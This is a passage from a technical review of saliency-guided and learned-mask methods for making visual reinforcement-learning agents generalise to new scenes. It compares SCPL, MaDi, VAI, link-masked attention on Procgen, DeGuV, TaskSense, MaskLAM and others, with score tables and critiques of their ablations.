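Sun and colleagues argue that SGQN finds the right regions in ordinary frames but loses them in altered ones, and they blame the decoder. Their own method, SCPL, drops it. It computes a second saliency mask for the altered frame $s' = \tau(s)$ and applies both the Q-value loss and the consistency loss to both frames:

$$L = L_Q(s) + L_Q(s') + \lambda\big[L_C(s) + L_C(s')\big]$$

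SCPL also trains the encoder to predict the next features and the reward, and penalises the policy for choosing different actions in $s$ and $s'$.

| Test | SVEA | SGQN | SCPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five control tasks, easier test | 848 | 906 | 930 |
| Five control tasks, harder test | 467 | 747 | 853 |
| Three robot tasks, easier test | 48.5 | 36.7 | 73.6 |
| Three robot tasks, harder test | 46.7 | 42.0 | 65.1 |
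| Driving distance in new weather | 162 | 208 | 352 |

On the control tasks, SGQN's scores and spreads match those that Bertoin and colleagues published, so Sun and colleagues probably copied them instead of training new agents. SCPL's advantage on these tasks is also based on only three runs per task.

Most of that advantage doesn't come from saliency. With only the losses in the formula, the agent scored 733 in the harder test, slightly below SGQN. Adding the penalty on the policy raised the score to 819, and predicting features and rewards raised it to 853. The score of 733 shows that an agent can do about as well as SGQN without predicting masks, as long as it learns Q-values from altered frames. SVEA does that without saliency and scored 467, so the saliency terms may add up to 266 points. Testing SCPL without those terms would have given a more direct estimate.

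Sun and colleagues found that SGQN did worse than SVEA in both of their robot tests, whereas Bertoin and colleagues had found the opposite. In the tests by Bertoin and colleagues, a robot had to reach a mark on a table in three scenes with new colours and textures, and SGQN averaged 24.9 to SVEA's −6.1. When Sun and colleagues tested the same task, SGQN scored 28.2 and 18.9, and SVEA scored 32.2 and 27.8. The two groups used different test scenes and training lengths, but SVEA's result changed far more than SGQN's, so SGQN's advantage on robots may have depended on a weak run of SVEA. SGQN's results were also uneven in the original tests. When the robot had to put a peg in a box, SGQN scored −72.0 in one new scene, compared with 16.9 for SODA.

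Agents can also be made robust without saliency. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) train an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, and they require the model to predict the same future features from ordinary and altered frames. The agent's average score across six control tasks and seven kinds of visual change was 778, compared with 752 for the best rival and 726 for SVEA. SGQN was not among the eight rivals, so these results don't settle whether training with or without saliency is better.

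### Saliency without a reward

SGQN needs a reward because its maps come from a Q-value. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, from April 2026, removes this requirement with successor features. Its method, SRCP, learns from recorded behaviour without rewards and describes each state by a list of features $\varphi(s)$. The successor features are the discounted totals of those features that the agent can expect if it follows a skill $z$:

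$$\psi(s,a,z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \varphi(s_{t+1})\Big], \qquad Q = \psi(s,a,z)^\top z$$

The vector $z$ specifies both the skill and the weight of each feature. If the features were speed and height, with expected totals of 8 and 3, the skill $z = (1, 0.5)$ would have a Q-value of $1 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 3 = 9.5$. Every skill therefore has a Q-value before the agent is given a task. SRCP takes the gradient of this Q-value with respect to the image and keeps the top-ranked pixels. When the agent is given a task, it uses 10,000 transitions with rewards to find the $z$ that best fits the task, with no further training.

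SRCP trains the encoder on two prediction tasks rather than requiring the Q-value to match on the full and masked frames. One task is to predict the next frame's features from the current frame and action, and the other is to predict the action from two successive frames. SRCP also trains on both tasks with the current frame masked, and a weight $\beta$ sets how much the masked versions count.

Varying $\beta$ isolates the effect of saliency better than any of SGQN's ablations. On four tasks with a simulated walker, the average score was 341 with $\beta = 0$, 373 with 0.2, 439 with 0.5 and 396 with 1. An agent without either prediction problem scored 345, so the full-frame versions added nothing and the masked ones accounted for the whole gain. Relying too heavily on masked frames reduced the gain, perhaps because the masks hide some of what the encoder needs to predict movement. The scores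 come from only four runs per task, and again there was no test with random masks.

Removing the saliency-guided encoder lowered the average from 485 to 352 for a four-legged robot and from 50 to 44 for a robot arm. It made almost no difference for a running cheetah (602 against 600). SRCP needed little extra computation, taking 24.4 hours to train compared with 24.2 for HILP, the successor-feature method it builds on.

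No published study compares SRCP with SGQN, and their scores aren't comparable because SGQN trains on the reward of the task it will face. SRCP's results do show how well saliency works without augmentation. In the main tests, its walker agents averaged 453, compared with 238 for HILP. In the easier video test, they averaged 160 and HILP's averaged 84, so both methods kept about 35% of their scores. SRCP's higher score with a new background therefore seems to reflect better skills in general rather than more resistance to distraction.

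## Do learned masks still work in scenes the agent has never seen?

SGQN uses masks only in training, but an agent that acts through a mask has to compute one for every frame, even in a new scene. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out that hiding irrelevant detail should help the policy in a new scene only if the network that computes the mask still hides the right things there, and that network learned from the same few scenes as the policy. The mask generators of Wu and colleagues did carry over between some Atari games, but those agents kept learning from reward in the new game. In a zero-shot test, the agent has no chance to correct a bad mask.

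### A pixel mask trained by the critic

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) puts a small network called the Masker in front of a SAC agent. Its three convolutional layers compute a mask value for every pixel. The Masker adds 0.2% to the agent's parameters and is trained only on the critic's loss, the error in the predicted Q-values, whose gradient passes back through the masked image. Hiding a pixel that the Q-value depends on raises this error, so the Masker learns to leave it visible.

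That doesn't explain why the Masker would hide a useless pixel. If the background never changes, a background pixel of brightness $b$ with mask value $m$ and weight $v$ adds the same amount, $vmb$, to every Q-value. The rest of the network can subtract this constant, so the loss is the same whether the pixel is hidden or not. MaDi therefore also trains on copies of the frames blended with random photographs, as SVEA does. The pixel's brightness now varies while the correct Q-value stays the same. If its variance is $\sigma^2$, the pixel adds about

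$$v^2 m^2 \sigma^2$$

to the expected squared error, and lowering $m$ reduces it. Lowering $v$ would work too, which is how SVEA can learn to ignore a background without a mask.

Grooten and colleagues trained agents with and without each ingredient on six tasks from Hansen and Wang's benchmark. The table gives average scores in the harder video test.

| | No photographs | Photographs blended in |
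|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 (SAC) | 481 (SVEA) |
| Mask | 183 | 664 (MaDi) |

The mask added almost nothing by itself, but it added 183 points when combined with the photographs. The gain varied by task. The score in ball in cup rose from 327 to 758, while the walking score fell slightly, from 526 to 504. In the easier test, MaDi scored only slightly higher than SVEA (863 against 845). In the harder test, MaDi averaged 632 on the five tasks that SGQN's main tests also used, below the 748 published for SGQN.

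MaDi and SVEA were also trained on a real robot arm to point its camera at a red dot on a monitor. With videos playing behind the dot, MaDi earned 0.74 reward per step near the end of each attempt, compared with 0.47 for SVEA. But MaDi also earned more without the videos (1.95 against 1.18), and both agents kept about 40% of their reward when the videos played. On the robot, the mask seems to have helped the agent learn the task more than it helped it ignore the videos.

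### Recovering a clean mask from altered frames

Wang, Lian and Yu (2021), in *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mask before the agent learned anything from reward. Their method, VAI, needs 5,000 transitions of random play and has three stages:

1. A version of Transporter finds keypoints on whatever moves, and VAI merges the blobs around them into a rough foreground.
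2. A decoder turns the foreground features into an image. This image still contains traces of the usual background, which the decoder can draw from its own bias terms. VAI therefore decodes an empty feature grid as well, subtracts the result and applies a threshold to get a clean mask.
3. VAI adds artificial distractors to the frames, including random colours, boxes and darkened copies of the foreground. A new network learns to recover the clean mask from these altered frames.

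Only the last network runs during play. It passes the agent a frame with the background removed.

The assumption that the background stays still replaces labels, but it is sometimes not enough. In a task where an arm must reach a target, the target stays put for the whole episode, so Transporter would treat it as background. For half of their frame pairs in this task, Wang and colleagues took the two frames from different episodes, which made the target appear to move. They had to know that the target mattered to make this change.

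In tests with random colours, VAI averaged 793 over nine control tasks, compared with 467 for SAC and 531 for PAD, a method that keeps adjusting the encoder during the test. The clearest evidence about the mask comes from a robot arm that learned to open a drawer on a grid-patterned surface. Wang and colleagues then replaced the grid with photographs of other materials. The table gives success rates as they added each part of the method.

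| Agent | Grid (training) | Wood | Metal | Fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98% | 18% | 35% | 2% |
| Plus altered images for the policy | 100% | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Plus a mask network trained on clean frames | 100% | 18% | 13% | 38% |
| Plus distractors in the mask network's training | 100% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

The third row shows the problem that Horsch and colleagues describe. The mask worked well on the grid, but on metal the agent did worse with the mask than without it. After training with distractors, the mask network worked on surfaces it had never seen, though not on all of them. On marble, the full method opened the drawer only 43% of the time.

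MaDi and VAI therefore work in new scenes largely because of augmentation. Whoever chooses the augmentations has to guess what kinds of change the agent will meet, and the mask may fail on other kinds.

### Masking the links between tokens

Horsch and colleagues tried to make the mask generalise through its structure. In their agent, the feature vectors from a convolutional network, each with a code for its position, pass through several layers of self-attention. The vectors are called tokens. The mask closes some of the links between tokens instead of hiding pixels. For tokens $i$ and $j$ in layer $l$, the link is open with probability

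$$P(M^l_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\big(q^l_i \cdot k^l_j + \beta\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The network computes $q^l_i$ from token $i$ and $k^l_j$ from token $j$, separately from the queries and keys it uses for attention. The number $\beta$ sets how many links are open at the start of training. A closed link has an attention weight of exactly zero.

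Closing one link may not be enough to shut out a token, because its information can travel through other tokens. The method therefore counts complete paths from the input to the decision:

$$a = m^{\text{out}}\,(M^L + I)\cdots(M^2 + I)(M^1 + I)$$

The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the shortcut that carries each token unchanged to the next layer. The row $m^{\text{out}}$ is the mask of a final layer that combines the tokens for the policy. Entry $a_j$ is then the number of open paths from token $j$ to the decision.

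In an agent with two layers and two tokens, the player and a wall, each matrix $M + I$ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere when every link is open. Each token then has nine paths to the decision, 18 in total. If the only open link is the one from the player to the final layer, one path remains, and the wall can't affect the decision. If the link from the wall to the player's token in the first layer is also open, there is a second path, from the wall through the player, even though the link from the wall's own token to the final layer is still closed.

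An extra loss sets the share of paths that should stay open:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha - \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_j a_j\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest possible number of paths and $\alpha$ is the target share, 0.05 in the main tests. In the example, a single open path is 5.6% of the total, so the loss is almost zero. The target is a share of the paths, not the share of the screen that the agent uses. If we ignore the shortcuts and links close evenly across two layers and the final one, keeping 37% of the links in each leaves about 5% of the paths ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$).

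### Why two tokens may be better than a whole image

A mask that depends on the whole image has the form $M_i(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, so a change anywhere in the image can alter what it hides. In the first layer of the new design, each masking decision has the form $M(x_i, x_j)$ and depends on only two tokens. A screen with ten positions, each holding one of five things, has nearly ten million possible states, and an agent will see very few of them in training. But there are only 45 pairs of positions with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 cases, and 200 random screens would include nearly all of them. A new level will therefore consist mostly of pairs the agent has already seen, in a new arrangement.

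In later layers, the tokens contain information from elsewhere in the image, so the masks there can depend on more of it. Horsch and colleagues argue that closing links early limits this. But closing links doesn't protect the convolutional network that produces the tokens, so if a new texture changes every token, the pairs of tokens are new too.

The difference from MaDi is also smaller than Horsch and colleagues suggest. They treat its mask as a function of the whole image, but with three convolutional layers, each mask value depends only on a small patch around its pixel. With 3 × 3 filters, the patch would be 7 × 7 pixels, and the filters would have to be about 29 pixels wide to cover an 84-pixel frame. MaDi is limited instead because its mask depends on how each patch looks, so it can't learn that an enemy matters only when it is near the player. A mask on pairs can learn this because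 the tokens include their positions.

### Results on Procgen

Horsch and colleagues trained PPO agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each of ten Procgen games, with ten runs per game, then tested them on 100 unseen levels. They compared their own network with three others: a standard convolutional network, one with unmasked attention, and one that added a pixel mask like MaDi's to the attention.

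| Game | Convolutional, new levels | Attention, new levels | Pixel mask, new levels | Link mask, new levels | Attention, training levels | Link mask, training levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 | 14.42 | 26.51 |
| Chaser | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 | 3.19 | 9.33 |
| Climber | 5.01 | 5.71 | 5.54 | 6.76 | 7.69 | 9.19 |
| CoinRun | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 | 9.68 | 9.51 |
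| Dodgeball | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 | 5.33 | 13.24 |
| Fruitbot | 27.68 | 30.07 | 29.61 | 30.74 | 31.45 | 32.49 |
| Heist | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 | 6.46 | 8.36 |
| Leaper | 3.71 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 9.11 | 9.74 | 9.75 |
| Maze | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 | 5.78 | 9.77 |
| Starpilot | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 | 37.27 | 48.61 |

In dodgeball, where the agent mainly has to react to what is near it, attention with the link mask scored nearly three times as high as attention without it. The gains in fruitbot, CoinRun and leaper were 5% or less, and the convolutional network was slightly ahead in CoinRun. In maze, the improvement of 0.53 could be due to chance, given standard errors of 0.18 and 0.29. Horsch and colleagues expected little benefit there, because finding a way through a maze requires seeing most of the walls.

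Most of the improvement had already appeared in the training levels. In dodgeball, the agent with unmasked attention kept 72% of its training score in new levels, and the agent with the link mask kept 83%. At 72%, the link-mask agent would still have scored about 9.6. With the link mask, the percentage hardly changed in starpilot and climber. In maze it fell from 84% to 55%, because the agents learned the training mazes almost perfectly but did not learn how to solve new ones. The results are good evidence that the method produces better agents, but weaker evidence that its masks generalise unusually well.

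The pixel mask beat unmasked attention in only four of the ten games. Horsch and colleagues blame this on the mask's poor generalisation, and in one unseen dodgeball level the masked agent attended to areas that seemed to have no purpose. But they don't mention blending photographs into the frames, and MaDi gained almost nothing without that step. Procgen's backgrounds vary from level to level, but this may only partly substitute for the blending.

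It is also unclear how much the learned choice of links matters, because the agent samples its masks at random during training, and closing random links could by itself discourage overfitting. Horsch and colleagues varied the target share and found that any amount of sparsity helped in dodgeball and a wide range of values worked in most games. They did not report a test that closed the same number of links at random.

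### Masks from depth

A mask network has less to generalise if its input stays the same when the scene's appearance changes. *DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) computes the mask from a depth image, which records how far away each point is, and uses the mask to hide parts of the colour image. The critic's loss trains the mask network, as in MaDi. Instead of labels, the method relies on depth data from a camera or the simulator.

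The tests used simulated robot arms and three levels of change in texture, colour and brightness, with three runs per task. The table gives the returns for the block-lifting task.

| Method | Training scene | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaDi | 365 | 130 | 11 | 23 |
| DeGuV | 444 | 294 | 325 | 227 |

DeGuV averaged a return of 311 over four tasks and all four kinds of scene, compared with 200 for MaDi. In the changed scenes, DeGuV kept 82.5% of its training return and MaDi kept 45.7%.

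Pham and colleagues also compared the masks themselves. In one example from the lifting task, DeGuV's mask revealed 16% of the image in both the easy and the hard scene, while MaDi's revealed 76% in the easy scene and 54% in the hard one. DeGuV's masks were stable because new colours don't change the depth image, so the mask network's input was not really new. A moved camera or an unfamiliar object would be a harder test. DeGuV also trains its encoder to give matching features for ordinary and altered frames, and Pham and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from the mask alone.

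### Masks from the agent's own actions

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) builds on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on the model's predictions. Before the agent processes a new frame, *TaskSense* predicts the mask from the world model's previous state, choosing which cells of an 8 × 8 grid to keep. A sudden change in the background therefore can't directly affect the mask for that frame, but an object that appears without warning could also be hidden at first.

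The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{dynamics}} + L_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{sparse}} + L_{\text{inverse}}$$

The sparse term penalises the average mask value, and the reconstruction term covers only the masked frame. The inverse-dynamics term trains a small network to predict the agent's last action from the change in features between two frames. A cheetah's legs are useful for this prediction, unlike a changing background, so the agent's recorded actions replace labels.

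TaskSense averaged 490 over six control tasks when a random photograph appeared behind the scene at every step, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. Nearly all of the gain came from three tasks, and both agents failed almost completely at making a one-legged robot hop. On plain backgrounds, TaskSense did worse (708 against 777), mostly because its walker ran more slowly. Islam and Huber describe no separate training on clean scenes, so the agents probably learned with the photographs present. If so, this tests learning despite distraction rather than zero-shot generalisation.

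The method assumes that whatever reveals the agent's action also matters for the task, but Islam and Huber acknowledge that this assumption can fail. A target the agent has to reach doesn't move when the agent acts, so it is little help in guessing the action. None of the six tasks has such a target. Replacing the random masks with fixed ones greatly reduced performance, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from training on frames with random parts hidden.

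### Masks from a segmentation model

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, avoid the need to compute a mask during play. Their method, MaskLAM, learns from videos that don't record which actions were taken. One network looks at two frames and produces a short code for what happened between them, and another uses the code and the first frame to predict the next frame. If the background moves, the code fills up with background motion. MaskLAM therefore counts prediction errors only on the agent's body:

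$$L = \frac{1}{\lVert M_{t+1}\rVert_1}\,\big\lVert M_{t+1}\odot(\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the real next frame, $\hat o_{t+1}$ is the predicted one and $M_{t+1}$ is a mask marking the agent. The mask comes from SAM 2.1, a pretrained model that outlines objects and follows them through a video, starting from a box that a person or program draws around the agent in the first frame. SAM's earlier training and this box therefore replace labels for the task. A policy then learns to predict the codes from ordinary frames, and a decoder learns to turn codes into movements from a small set of recorded actions.

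The table gives performance with moving backgrounds as a share of the expert's. The control tasks also had changing colours and a shaking camera.

| Method | Control tasks, return | Robot-arm tasks, success |
|---|---|---|
| Same method without masks | 0.076 | 0.636 |
| MaskLAM with SAM masks | 0.358 | 0.832 |
| MaskLAM with perfect masks | 0.378 | 0.843 |
| Rival trained with 128,000 recorded actions | 0.566 | 0.781 |

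SAM's masks were almost as useful as perfect ones from the simulator. Fechner and colleagues also shrank or enlarged the perfect masks by up to three pixels, and the codes still matched the true actions better than those from competing methods that used no action records in the first stage. Hiding the background in the input worked about as well as leaving it out of the loss, but the team prefers leaving it out of the loss because the network still receives the pixels of objects that the agent touches. The agents were trained and tested on the same types of distraction, so the results don't show how well the policy would handle a new type.

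### Guiding attention in large robot policies

Segmentation can also guide the attention of a large pretrained policy. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedVLA*, added attention heads to $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model, and trained some of them to attend to the object the robot should handle. The added loss is $-\log m$, where $m$ is the share of attention that falls inside the object's mask. Pretrained models drew the masks and people checked them, and 92% of episodes needed no correction. The robot doesn't need the masks after training.

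On a benchmark that changes the camera position, lighting, background and layout, this guidance raised success from 68.2% to 73.4%, and from 69.6% to 77.4% when only the layout changed. Jia and colleagues also varied how strongly the heads attended to the right areas. As they raised this from 25% to 100%, success with changed layouts rose from 61.3% to about 75%, which is better evidence than a comparison of attention maps. On real robots with extra objects on the table, success rose from 44.2% to 67.5%, but those robots also had heads for depth and for the current stage of the task.

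*ATA* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses no extra training. At selected steps, it turns the policy's own attention map into a mask that fades the less attended parts of the image to grey. Combined with a second mask that follows the direction of the robot's gripper, this improved three pretrained policies by 2.0% to 5.3%, but the results don't separate the effects of the two masks. If a new scene draws the policy's attention to the wrong object, the attention mask will fade the object the policy needs.
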